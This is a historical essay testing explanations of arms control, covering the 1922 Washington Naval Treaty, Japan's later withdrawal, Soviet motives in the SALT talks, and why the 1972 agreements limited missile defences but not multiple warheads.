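Katō explained this difficulty to Hughes and to the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, on 2 December. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records an American diplomat quoting the minutes at a State Department meeting in 1936. Katō still believed that Japan was entitled to 70%, and he asked how, if he conceded 60%, he could justify it to his own people. He suggested it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would make the same promise about some of its own islands.

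Hughes first suggested that each country remain free to build fortifications, but that the other could end the whole naval agreement if it did. He eventually accepted a freeze as part of a general settlement, but kept Hawaii out of the freeze. Article XIX of the treaty barred new bases and stronger coastal defences in Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups, including Formosa (now Taiwan). Japan's home islands, Australia and New Zealand were exempt.

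The ban made Japan's inferior ratio less of a handicap. Guam is about 3,300 miles from Hawaii, and Manila is 1,500 miles farther, so an American fleet needed somewhere to refuel on the way. Teaching American History estimated that Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks of the start of a war, and that the Americans would then need about three years to regain a base in the region. It argued that the dispute over a 10:6 or 10:7 ratio had distracted attention from Japan's real gain.

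His criticism assumes that the United States would otherwise have built the bases. Hughes expected Congress to refuse the money, and Maurer thinks he was right. When American officials reviewed the question in 1936, Admiral William Standley remarked that the country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them. Hughes had again given up something the United States could have built but probably would not have.

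Japan also refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had just completed, partly with public donations, and scrapped the older *Settsu* instead. To preserve the ratio, the United States finished two of its new battleships and scrapped two older ones, while Britain gained the right to build two new ships in place of four old ones. This building departed from Hughes's plan for an immediate halt to all construction. The planned ceilings of 500,000 and 300,000 tons, which The Spectator (1921) had reported in November, also rose.

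| Final treaty terms, in tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet after the exchange of ships | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 |
| Ceiling for replacement ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

Britain could keep more tonnage at first because its ships were older. France and Italy each accepted a ceiling of 175,000 tons. Each country had to report the size of every new capital ship and when it began and finished building it, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors.

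### Testing the four claims

The treaty is strong evidence against the claim that rivals limit arms only when they are level. Japan accepted a meaningful limit at 60% of American or British strength. The ratio in capital ships was the measure Katō had to defend at home, though Article XIX arguably made Japan equal or even superior in its own region. Britain and the United States weren't level either. They accepted equal limits as a compromise, because Britain led in ships afloat and the United States was expected to pull ahead with the ships it was building.

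A wish to lock in a lead doesn't explain the result much better. If that had been the priority, Britain would have demanded a ceiling based only on ships afloat, and the United States would have insisted on finishing its 1916 programme. Both governments accepted less. The United States secured a lasting advantage over Japan, but a smaller one than its shipyards were about to produce. In return, it became Britain's equal at sea after completing only two more of its fifteen unfinished ships.

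Japan was behind the United States and accepted limits to stop the gap from growing. If both countries had finished what they were building, Japan would have fallen from 60% of American tonnage in newer ships to about 50%. Its eight additional ships would have raised it to almost 80%, but only if Japan could pay for them and the United States ordered nothing more. Katō doubted that Japan could pay, and Harding was threatening to order more ships.

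The claim that governments accept limits when they fear the future explains Britain best. Britain was ahead, expected to be overtaken, and accepted equality before that happened. The United States is harder to explain because the answer depends on what Harding expected from Congress. If he believed that it would pay for the fleet, he expected to win the race and signed anyway, which the claim cannot explain. If he believed that it wouldn't, he gave up a lead he didn't expect to gain. The vote for Borah's resolution suggests that Harding's doubts were justified, but Harding's private threats show that he hadn't given up on the programme.

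Fear may have helped Britain, Japan and the United States to agree. Britain worried about American industry, Japan about American wealth, and President Harding about Congress. When all sides are pessimistic about how they would fare without a deal, they will accept a wider range of terms.

The military balance was also only part of the negotiation. At the same conference, the United States, Britain, Japan and France signed a treaty promising to respect each other's Pacific islands, and the powers promised in another treaty not to seek new privileges in China. Britain and Japan ended an alliance that the United States opposed. In 1936 Norman Davis, a senior American negotiator, described the bargain as trading American superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability. This supports the emphasis in *To Arms Control or Not* on the rivals' wider diplomacy.

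### From battleships to cruisers

Hughes had also proposed limiting cruisers and destroyers to a total of 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. Britain wanted to abolish submarines, which had nearly starved it of supplies during the war. When the conference refused, the British delegation rejected any limit on the number of cruisers while submarines existed, according to the New Zealand delegate's report, held by the National Library of New Zealand. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on their total number or tonnage.

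Navies responded by building large cruisers up to those limits, so the treaty shifted the race away from the ships that both sides had agreed to count. In the five years after the conference, Britain began almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. American admirals wanted large cruisers too, but Congress at first authorised eight and funded only two, which suggests that Harding's doubts about its willingness to pay were reasonable.

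Attempts to extend the ratio to smaller ships failed at Geneva in 1927. The American admiral Hilary Jones threatened Japan with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth" if it rejected 10:10:6. But the conference broke down mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. Britain was ahead in cruisers, wanted to keep 70 to protect its long trade routes, and had no American building programme to fear.

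The three powers succeeded in London in 1930, after the stock-market crash. They extended the ban on new capital ships to the end of 1936 and set limits on smaller warships. Admiral Katō Kanji, by then chief of Japan's naval staff, demanded 70% of American tonnage. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan received 69.75% in smaller warships overall but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers, the type that both navies valued most. The negotiators softened this by having the United States delay its construction, so that Japan would have 72.2% of American heavy-cruiser strength in 1935 and its share would fall only afterwards.

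The compromise let Japan meet its own target until the next conference, but Japan's position would worsen if the limits continued. British codebreakers read Japanese telegrams during the talks, as their American counterparts had done in 1921. In documents published by Aberystwyth University, the Japanese Admiralty demanded firmness early in the conference, while the delegation later signalled that it was willing to compromise, so agreement between the delegates did not mean that Tokyo agreed.

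### Why Japan left

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get the London treaty accepted. An attacker shot Hamaguchi six weeks after its final approval, and he later died of his wounds. Katō Kanji lost the argument over the treaty, but in the next few years he and his allies drove its supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

*The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) records that Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The treaty required two years' notice and could not expire before the end of 1936. At the second London conference, which opened in December 1935, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum fleet for all three powers. Its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936 when Britain and the United States refused. In a statement reproduced by ibiblio, the American government argued that equal fleets would make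 Japan superior, because the United States had to defend more places while Japan could concentrate its ships in one ocean.

There is a good case that the inferior ratio caused Japan's exit. When Japan accepted the 60% ratio in Washington, Katō Kanji swore that war with America had begun that day, and he spent the rest of the decade organising opposition to the limit. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, years of bargaining had turned naval ratios into measures of national status as well as safety. Opponents could easily present a permanent limit below America's as an insult, and each new conference gave them another chance to do so.

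However, the ratio alone does not explain the timing or size of Japan's later demand for parity. Japan observed the capital-ship ratio for more than a decade. In November 1921 Katō Tomosaburō said that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's, according to The Spectator. His opponents wanted 70%, which Japan nearly received for smaller ships in the London compromise of 1930, and they then demanded 100%. If the missing ten percentage points had been the real grievance, that compromise should have reduced the pressure, although the test is imperfect because Japan did not get 70% in heavy cruisers.

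The biggest changes by 1935 were in what Japan's leaders wanted and who made the decisions. Japan had seized Manchuria from China and left the League of Nations. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* attributes the withdrawal to a younger, more militant group of officers who wanted a foreign policy less deferential to the United States. Katō Tomosaburō had accepted the ratio to avoid a war and an arms race that Japan would lose. The ratio was an obstacle for officers who wanted freedom to expand in Asia, even though it protected Japan from American shipbuilding.

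Britain and the United States also made less effort to save the agreement. Roosevelt sent an admiral and a diplomat to London instead of cabinet members. He had already persuaded Congress in 1934 to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years, all within the treaty limits. The 1922 freeze had kept Japan from falling further behind, but the United States, the richer power, had not yet built its full allowance, so Japan's relative strength could now decline even if everyone complied.

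Japan's decision to leave is nevertheless hard to explain by the expected balance. Japanese diplomats and generals warned that leaving would provoke an arms race, which American and British leaders were confident they would win. The finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, still argued that Japan could not afford a confrontation. The naval leadership rejected a limit that protected Japan from a richer rival and hoped to make up for smaller numbers with better weapons. These included the *Yamato* class, the world's most powerful battleships when they entered service in the early 1940s.

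## Did the Soviet Union wait for parity before it negotiated?

In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller fleet than its rivals, partly because it could not afford to catch up. The Soviet Union was further behind in nuclear weapons after the Second World War, but its leaders chose to build more of them. They turned down the main American proposals to limit nuclear forces until the late 1960s, when they had almost as many land-based intercontinental missiles as the United States. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969 and produced their first limits in 1972. This sequence fits the claim that a weaker power waits for parity, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to negotiate by then, and they reached parity at different times on different measures.

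### From the Baruch Plan to SALT

The table compares land-based intercontinental missiles, the category in which the Soviet Union caught up first. The figures for 1964 and 1967 are approximate.

| Date | Event | American missiles | Soviet missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Soviet Union rejects the Baruch Plan | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | Soviet Union rejects a missile freeze | Over 800 | About 200 |
| June 1967 | Glassboro summit sets no date for talks | 1,054 | About 600 |
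| July 1968 | Both governments announce readiness for talks | 1,054 | About 900 |
| August 1968 | Invasion of Czechoslovakia delays the talks | 1,054 | About 900 |
| November 1969 | SALT opens | 1,054 | 1,100 to 1,500 expected by 1970 |
| May 1972 | Both governments sign the first limits | 1,054 | 1,527 (in October) |

The Nixon Foundation gives the American total for 1969 and American estimates of Soviet missiles for 1968 and 1970. The 1972 estimate is from the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*.

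In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control the dangerous stages of atomic production and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to submit its own project to control while the Americans still had their weapons. Even after the Americans gave them up, only they would have known how to make more. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. According to a once-confidential history of the Johnson administration by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), the United States withdrew the plan in 1955 because it could no longer verify that every bomb was gone.

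In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear delivery vehicles, such as long-range missiles, and of the defences against them. A freeze at the 1964 numbers would have preserved an American lead of roughly four to one. Soviet negotiators complained that the freeze left out tactical missiles and would permit a planned NATO nuclear force under joint control. In August, after the Americans explained how they wanted to verify the freeze, the negotiators also objected to the amount of inspection. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept measures that preserved American superiority.

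The two governments had already disagreed about ratios in their 1962 plans for general disarmament. The United States proposed equal percentage cuts at each stage, which would reduce both forces but keep the ratio between them the same. A 30% cut to forces of 800 and 200 missiles, for example, would leave 560 and 140. The Soviet Union wanted to eliminate all nuclear delivery vehicles and foreign bases at the outset. That would have ended the American nuclear lead, but American officials objected that it would also have preserved Soviet superiority in conventional forces.

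Johnson tried again in 1967, when anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, which shoot down incoming missiles, had become an urgent issue. The Soviet Union was building them and the United States was considering doing the same. In June Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained how each side built more weapons in response to the other's. Kosygin was not prepared for the discussion. He insisted that any talks cover offensive weapons too, and said he would have to consult Moscow.

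Johnson wrote to Kosygin twice more in the first half of 1968. On 27 June the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said his government was ready to exchange views on limiting strategic weapons, and Johnson announced the talks on 1 July. The Soviet side proposed starting in Geneva on 30 September. But Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August, and the Johnson administration never settled on a new date. After the American election in November, Soviet leaders preferred to deal with the incoming president, Richard Nixon.

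Nixon was in no hurry to start talks, according to *The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente*, a chapter in a book on the balance of power in Asia. He wanted to approach China first and to keep his freedom to develop ABM defences and MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target). SALT opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Soviet leaders had decided to negotiate by the summer of 1968, when they were still about 150 land-based missiles behind. The delay after August 1968 is therefore not evidence that they were still waiting for parity.

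The Soviet Union was much further behind in other categories. In 1969 the United States also had 656 submarine missiles and 576 bombers, which brought its total, including land-based missiles, to 2,286. The CIA estimated that even in October 1972 the Soviet Union had only 516 submarine missile launchers and 195 heavy bombers and tankers. Adding those later figures to the highest forecast for Soviet land-based missiles in 1970 gives 2,211, still below the American total for 1969.

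The Soviet Union had reached strategic parity before it agreed to talk. In September 1967 McNamara still claimed that the United States was ahead in deliverable explosive power, but he said that it could not disarm the Soviet Union with a first strike and that the Soviet Union could inflict unacceptable damage in return. If Soviet leaders had been waiting for this kind of parity, they could have agreed to talks at Glassboro. The timing fits better if they were watching the number of land-based missiles, which was close to equal by 1968.

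### What Soviet officials said about equality

From the start, American observers cited parity as the reason for the Soviet decision to negotiate. On the day of Johnson's announcement, Downs (1968) argued in the ABC News broadcast *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* that the Soviet general staff would not have approved the talks without parity. Later American accounts often repeat this explanation, but they infer the motive from the missile count.

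Soviet diplomats themselves gave a similar reason. At the end of February 1967, Gromyko handed the American ambassador a statement accusing the United States of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation. He wanted "equally to ensure the security of each side" by reducing offensive weapons to strictly limited numbers. In September 1968, while the two governments exchanged draft principles for the talks, the Soviet side added that neither should gain a military advantage and both should have equal security.

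The US Defense Department wanted to delete "equal" because it might imply equal numbers in one or more weapon categories. Other officials replied that the United States had already endorsed equality in a 1961 joint statement, so they settled on "security should be assured equally for both sides". Both governments evidently understood that the wording could affect how many weapons each side was allowed.

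Yuriy Lebedev, a Soviet military expert at the first round of SALT, later described parity as an achievement of all the Soviet peoples and not just the military, according to a summary of his interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. His remark supports the view that equality mattered to Soviet officials, but he made it after the decision to negotiate. The statements of 1967 and 1968 date from the time of that decision, but they were also bargaining positions. A government that only wanted fewer American weapons would have made the same appeal to equal security.

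### Would easier inspection have been enough?

The Soviets may also have refused limits because of the inspections involved. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that a state will refuse limits if the inspections would expose too much, and Soviet negotiators raised this objection repeatedly. In 1964 they rejected an American proposal to stop producing material for nuclear weapons, saying it might reveal the size of their stockpile and endanger their security. They had much less material than the Americans. That year the negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin hinted that something might be done about the missile freeze if the Americans dropped their demands for inspection, but he made no counterproposal.

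The Americans did drop them three years later. On 23 March 1967 the US ambassador delivered a proposal for talks in Moscow on limits that each side would verify with its own intelligence, which by then included satellites. The United States wrote that the limits should not "freeze an advantage to one or the other side", and the Soviet government did not reply.

This is some of the best evidence for the parity explanation, because the Americans had removed the main stated objection to a freeze while the gap in missiles was still wide. If inspection had been the only obstacle, the offer should have led to talks. Inspection may still have mattered, because without satellites the United States might have kept demanding inspectors, and the two sides might not have reached an agreement in 1972 even at equal numbers.

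The Vietnam War could be part of the reason Soviet leaders avoided the missile talks, but it does not explain this alone. According to the U.S. State Department, relations deteriorated in 1965 and then nearly froze on the Soviet side for much of the next two years. At Glassboro, Kosygin said he saw no chance of disarmament while the conflicts in Vietnam and the Middle East continued. Yet Soviet leaders were evidently willing to sign arms agreements with the United States during the war. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons from outer space in 1967 and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, although neither limited its missiles.

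### Missile defences, money and China

Fear of American missile defences is harder to separate from parity as an explanation. Between Glassboro and the announcement of July 1968, the Soviet Union added hundreds of missiles, but the United States also decided to build a limited ABM system, which McNamara announced in September 1967. Either change could have persuaded Soviet leaders to negotiate. In February 1967 Kosygin still defended such systems in public, saying that they prevented "the death of people" and did not cause the arms race. Any Soviet fear of American defences therefore probably began after that.

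Their behaviour once the talks had begun shows the fear more clearly. Garrity and Mahan record in *Nixon and Arms Control* that in December 1970 the Soviet side formally proposed an agreement on ABM systems, leaving limits on offensive weapons for later. This would have restricted the more ambitious American defence programme while the Soviet missile build-up continued. Lebedev recalled that both delegations came to see ABM deployment as the main problem. The proposal also counts against a simple version of the parity explanation, because by then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in land-based missiles and its leaders were still trying to avoid a ceiling on them.

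The evidence about MIRVs is weaker. The Soviet Union had reason to worry about the American lead in developing them, but it signed the 1972 agreements even though they did not limit MIRVs.

The Soviet Union was under economic pressure to limit military spending. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, suggested freezing or reducing military budgets and said that the Soviet Union had quite enough missiles. The United States declined a formal agreement, but within months both governments announced cuts to their military budgets. Soviet negotiators nevertheless turned down Johnson's proposed missile freeze in 1964. The Soviet Union could therefore want to save money and still refuse limits on missiles. In *Soviet Interests in SALT*, a RAND paper written during the talks, Wolfe (1971) judged that economic pressure had helped bring the Soviet Union to SALT but had not been the main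 influence on its strategic policy.

Economic pressure may have mattered more to the Soviet decision to sign an agreement than to the decision to negotiate, because the pressure grew after talks had been decided on. According to *The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente*, the missile build-up contributed to an economic slowdown that increased Soviet interest in a successful agreement in the second half of 1970, and the poor harvest of 1972 added to the need for Western trade and credit.

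The timing of the conflict with China is similar. The Soviet Union and China had been rivals for years, but the border crisis that brought them close to war came in 1969, after the Soviet Union had agreed to SALT. The crisis may have delayed the talks, which began only after Soviet and Chinese negotiators had started discussing the border. China gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to reach an agreement once the United States began improving relations with Beijing. On 5 October 1971 the White House announced that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, would make a second visit to Beijing, and Nixon's trip to Moscow was announced a week later. Nixon privately believed that Soviet civilian leaders wanted better relations because of China and the economy, while the Soviet military resisted arms control.

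The wish to be recognized as an equal is the hardest motive to test, because a government would demand equality whether it sought prestige or was protecting its military position. The American message of March 1967 offers a partial test. It promised that limits would "ensure the security of each side", which was close to what Gromyko had asked for a few weeks earlier. The Soviet silence that followed suggests that acknowledging equality in words was not enough without the missiles to support it. But Soviet leaders may have wanted the missiles for the status they would bring.

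Parity thus best explains why the Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1964 and agreed to talk in 1968. Missile defences help to explain what it asked for in the talks, and China and the economy help to explain why it wanted to finish them by 1972.

### Was the 1963 test ban an exception?

The Soviet Union signed a major nuclear agreement in August 1963, when it was far behind in missiles and five years before it agreed to SALT. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty counts against the strictest version of Morriss's claim, that a laggard never accepts meaningful limits.

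The Limited Test Ban Treaty left the balance of nuclear forces almost untouched. Both countries could still build as many missiles and warheads as they liked and continue testing underground. The treaty did not require inspectors, because each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater from outside the other's territory. Nixon and Kissinger later belittled the treaty's strategic importance, though Nixon envied the political credit it had brought President John F. Kennedy.

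The treaty restricted how both countries could develop new weapons. In 1967 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that deploying missile defences might endanger continued adherence to it. But the treaty limited testing methods equally for both countries, whereas a freeze in 1964 would have held the Soviet Union at a quarter of American missile strength.

The negotiations for a comprehensive test ban are harder to reconcile with the parity explanation. Such a ban would have covered underground tests too, making it more difficult for the Soviet Union to improve its warheads while it was behind. Yet after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory to verify a comprehensive ban. In April 1963 the United States and Britain asked for seven. Khrushchev withdrew his offer when the final talks began in July, and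 the three governments settled for the partial ban.

He may have expected the Americans to refuse, since they had originally wanted 20 inspections a year. But if the offer was sincere, at least one Soviet leader was willing to accept a significant limit on weapons development while his country was behind. The parity explanation is therefore safer if it is confined to limits on the size of nuclear forces. Applying it to every arms agreement would mean dismissing the test ban, which does not fit it, as meaningless.

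### Why the United States wanted talks

The United States proposed limits from 1964 onwards, when it was well ahead, and its officials knew that a freeze would preserve the lead. In March 1967 Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told other senior officials that a freeze then would leave the United States with a clear lead in intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in shorter-range missiles and anti-ballistic missile systems. In the spring of 1968 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted any agreement to maintain overall American superiority in strategic numbers.

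American officials also expected their lead to shrink. The Joint Chiefs had warned in 1964 that the gap in nuclear material would narrow after 1965, and that a halt in production might eventually no longer favor the United States. This is evidence for both lock-in and fear of the future.

The American lead in land-based missiles had almost disappeared by the time Nixon took office in January 1969. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *SALT II*, his administration decided to join SALT because the Soviet Union had reached strategic parity. The United States had stopped adding strategic missiles and bombers, while the Soviet Union was quickly building more, including very large missiles that might threaten American missiles in their silos. Kissinger feared a Soviet breakout that the United States could not counter in time. A freeze would restrain the Soviet buildup without requiring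 the United States to cancel any planned launchers.

Nixon could not be sure of domestic support for a renewed arms race. Congress was reluctant to pay for Safeguard, his proposed ABM system, and opposition to the Vietnam War had made military spending less popular. Safeguard was also his main bargaining chip, because he hoped to trade limits on it for limits on Soviet missiles. Like Harding in 1921, he needed the rival to believe that the United States would keep building, even though Congress might refuse to pay for it.

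Garrity and Mahan also emphasise Nixon's wider diplomatic aims. He and Kissinger wanted to give Soviet leaders a stake in good relations, and hoped they would then cause less trouble elsewhere. Nixon also wanted credit for an agreement before the 1972 election, and negotiated through a private channel that he concealed from his secretary of state.

### Unequal ceilings in 1972

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences. The Interim Agreement capped land-based and submarine missile launchers for five years and allowed the Soviet Union more of both than the United States.

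| Launchers or bombers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Total under the ceilings | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Submarine launchers if replacing older land-based ones | 710 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers, not limited | About 450 | About 100 |

The Soviet Union was allowed 38% more missile launchers than the United States. Each side could replace some older land-based launchers with the same number of submarine launchers, but not the reverse, because submarines were harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

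The ceilings included Soviet launchers that were still under construction. In October 1972 the CIA counted 1,527 Soviet launchers on land and 516 on submarines, so even without exchanges the agreement left room for 91 more on land and 224 more on submarines. Hughes had argued in 1921 that unfinished American battleships should count as existing strength. In 1972 the same rule favoured the Soviet Union, which had the larger building programme.

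Several American advantages offset the difference. The agreement did not limit warheads, and American missiles were more accurate. Putting MIRVs on Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force, would raise their total warheads from about 1,100 to about 2,100, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), which sets out the American case for the agreement. The United States also had more bombers, and bases in Europe and Asia from which aircraft could reach the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators had wanted to count those forces or receive a higher ceiling as compensation. The Americans rejected both demands but still accepted unequal numbers in the final agreement.

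The notes also argued that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, so the agreement stopped the Soviet lead from growing and gave up no equality that would otherwise have lasted. This is the reasoning of a state that is losing ground on one measure, and it is sound if the American forecast was right. But it leaves out the possibility that, without an agreement, Congress would have been alarmed by Soviet numbers and paid for more launchers. Nixon thought that public opinion might turn that way if the Soviet Union seemed to be gaining superiority.

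Whether the two powers were level in 1972 again depends on the measure. The Soviet Union led in launchers and throw-weight (the payload missiles can carry), while the United States led in warheads, accuracy and bombers. Each side could still retaliate after a first strike. Both could call this parity, but the American advantages were easier to lose. The agreement banned additional heavy missiles but let the Soviet Union modernise the ones it had, and larger missiles could carry more warheads once it developed MIRVs.

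### The Senate asks for equal numbers

In 1968 the US Defense Department tried to remove the word "equal" from the principles for the talks. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers, and American senators were demanding equality. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defence budgets, objected to the higher Soviet ceilings in the Interim Agreement. When Congress approved the agreement that September, it adopted his amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits on intercontinental forces for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

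The request mattered because the next agreement was to be a treaty, which needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Nixon let Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative on the American delegation. When the second round of SALT began in November 1972, one basic American aim was for each side to have the same combined total of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, in whatever mixture it chose.

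American officials considered three possible ceilings. A limit of 2,500, the Soviet level at the time, would be the easiest to negotiate, but Kissinger was not sure that Congress would pay for enough American weapons to reach it, so equal ceilings might not produce equal forces. A limit of 2,200, the American level, would require Soviet cuts that he doubted he could get without giving something in return. A limit of about 1,500 would require large cuts on both sides.

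James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, thought that an equal number of launchers would not make American forces secure. He feared that the Soviet Union would put accurate MIRVs on its larger missiles, and that a couple of hundred of these missiles could then destroy most of the Minuteman force. He wanted what he called "essential equivalence", including rough equality in throw-weight. In August 1974 Kissinger asked him whether the United States could accept fewer launchers than the Soviet Union in exchange for a lead in missiles with MIRVs. Schlesinger said no, arguing that the lead would be worth little if American missiles lacked accuracy and throw-weight. A treaty with equal launcher totals could have satisfied Jackson's amendment and still left the Soviet advantage in throw-weight, which worried Schlesinger most.

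## Why did the United States limit missile defences but not multiple warheads?

Schlesinger worried about Soviet throw-weight because larger missiles could carry more MIRVs. Neither of the 1972 agreements limited MIRVs, but one of them, the ABM Treaty, restricted missile defences to a few sites. American officials believed the United States had the better technology in both fields, so a wish to protect a technical lead does not explain why they limited only missile defences. Fear of a surprise attack does not explain it either, because both technologies can make striking first more attractive.

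### How each technology rewards a first strike

The aim of limiting weapons that reward a first strike owes much to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. Cameron (2025) explains in *Negotiating Primacy* that this could mean limiting the accuracy of missiles that threaten the other side's forces. It could also mean banning defences that would protect an attacker from "ragged" retaliation, the weakened response of a country that has already lost many of its weapons.

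A missile defence is most useful to a country that strikes first, because it then has to stop only the warheads that survive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival can shoot down 150. If the country fires first, 850 warheads arrive and the defence makes little difference. If the rival fires first and destroys 800, the country has 200 left, of which only 50 arrive.

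MIRVs favour the attacker in a different way, because one missile can destroy several silos. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, called land-based MIRVs a "good killer, but not a good survivor". Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires them all destroys about 800 missiles and has none left, while the other side has about 200. If each missile carries three, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo using 667 missiles. It destroys about 960 missiles and has 333 left, while the other side has about 40.

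Each technology was also a reason to build the other. MIRVs were a cheap way to overwhelm a defence by sending more warheads than it had interceptors. Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965 partly as a hedge against Soviet defences, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). If both sides gave up defences, much of the case for MIRVs would disappear.

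### Moscow's defence and Safeguard

The Soviet missile defence system, known in the West as Galosh, protected only the area around Moscow. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, describes it as still rudimentary when SALT opened. But Nitze, who represented the Defense Department at the talks, warned Nixon that it would become a major threat if the Soviet Union extended it or its radars.

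Safeguard, which Nixon announced in March 1969, was much more ambitious on paper. Its first phase would protect two American missile fields. The full system of 12 sites, 19 radars and several hundred interceptors would also defend cities against a Chinese attack, an accidental launch or a limited Soviet attack. Many defence officials saw Safeguard as a first step toward a larger system.

Soviet leaders changed their position on missile defences as the American plans grew. Kosygin publicly defended such systems in February 1967, but by December 1969 most American observers assumed his government wanted to ban them. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed allowing each side to defend only its capital, and the Soviet delegation quickly agreed. Two months later Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, suggested a separate agreement on missile defences to Kissinger. In July 1971 Vladimir Semenov,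 the chief Soviet negotiator, explored a complete ban, which would have required the Soviet Union to give up the system it already had.

Kieninger attributes the change to a wish to avoid an expensive race in defences. Garrity and Mahan emphasise the aim of continuing the missile build-up. The two motives are compatible, since a government that expected to lose a race in defences and win one in missile numbers would have reason to hold both. But *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that historians have few internal Soviet documents with which to check either. Soviet interest in a ban is therefore weak evidence that Soviet leaders had accepted Schelling and Halperin's reasoning.

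### What the Senate would pay for

Johnson had wanted an ABM treaty partly for domestic reasons. A race to build missile defences would compete for money with the Vietnam War and his social programmes, but he expected conservatives to punish him if the United States held back alone. A treaty would let him avoid the expense without appearing to leave the country undefended.

Nixon wanted to build defences, but the Senate almost stopped him. In August 1969 senators split 50–50 on an amendment that would have banned Safeguard but allowed research on other systems. Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favour. Nitze, who had lobbied for the programme, blamed much of the opposition on disenchantment with the Vietnam War.

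There were also doubts that Safeguard would work. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles by 1978. According to a memo to Kissinger that June, 400 such missiles could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at the Minuteman force, and a few hundred interceptors looked "ineffectual" against that many. The forecast also made a MIRV ban look attractive.

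The vote changed the Defense Department's position on a treaty. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American skill in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet one, and had insisted that any agreement allow all 12 Safeguard sites. By autumn 1969 they had concluded that Congress would not pay for all 12 soon, and they began to favour strict limits, which would hold the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, already wanted strict limits because they thought defences were dangerous.

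Laird and Packard changed their minds again in the summer of 1970, when a Senate debate suggested that Congress might fund more sites to protect missile fields. By 1971 their department was demanding four American sites for every Soviet one. It later proposed placing short-range interceptors beside every American missile silo, with thousands of interceptors and hundreds of radars, while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow system. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they thought Soviet leaders would accept only equal limits.

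These reversals are good evidence about the Defense Department's motives. Laird and Packard's confidence in American technology did not change between 1969 and 1971, but their view of a treaty changed each time their forecast of congressional funding did. They judged the balance by what each country would actually deploy, and they feared that the Soviet Union would pull ahead.

### What Safeguard bought

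Nixon planned to trade Safeguard for limits on Soviet missiles, but some officials in Washington preferred to reach an ABM agreement first. They reasoned that once both sides had restricted their defences, neither would need more missiles to overcome them. Kissinger refused. In January 1971 he offered Dobrynin an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union would start no new land-based missile launchers while the two sides negotiated over offensive weapons.

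Soviet leaders accepted the principle in February but kept pressing for an agreement on defences first. In late April they agreed to discuss both together, and the two governments announced this on 20 May. So Safeguard had some bargaining value, even though Congress might never have paid for most of it. The Soviet Union had been trying to avoid the Interim Agreement's ceilings and would probably not have accepted them in return for nothing.

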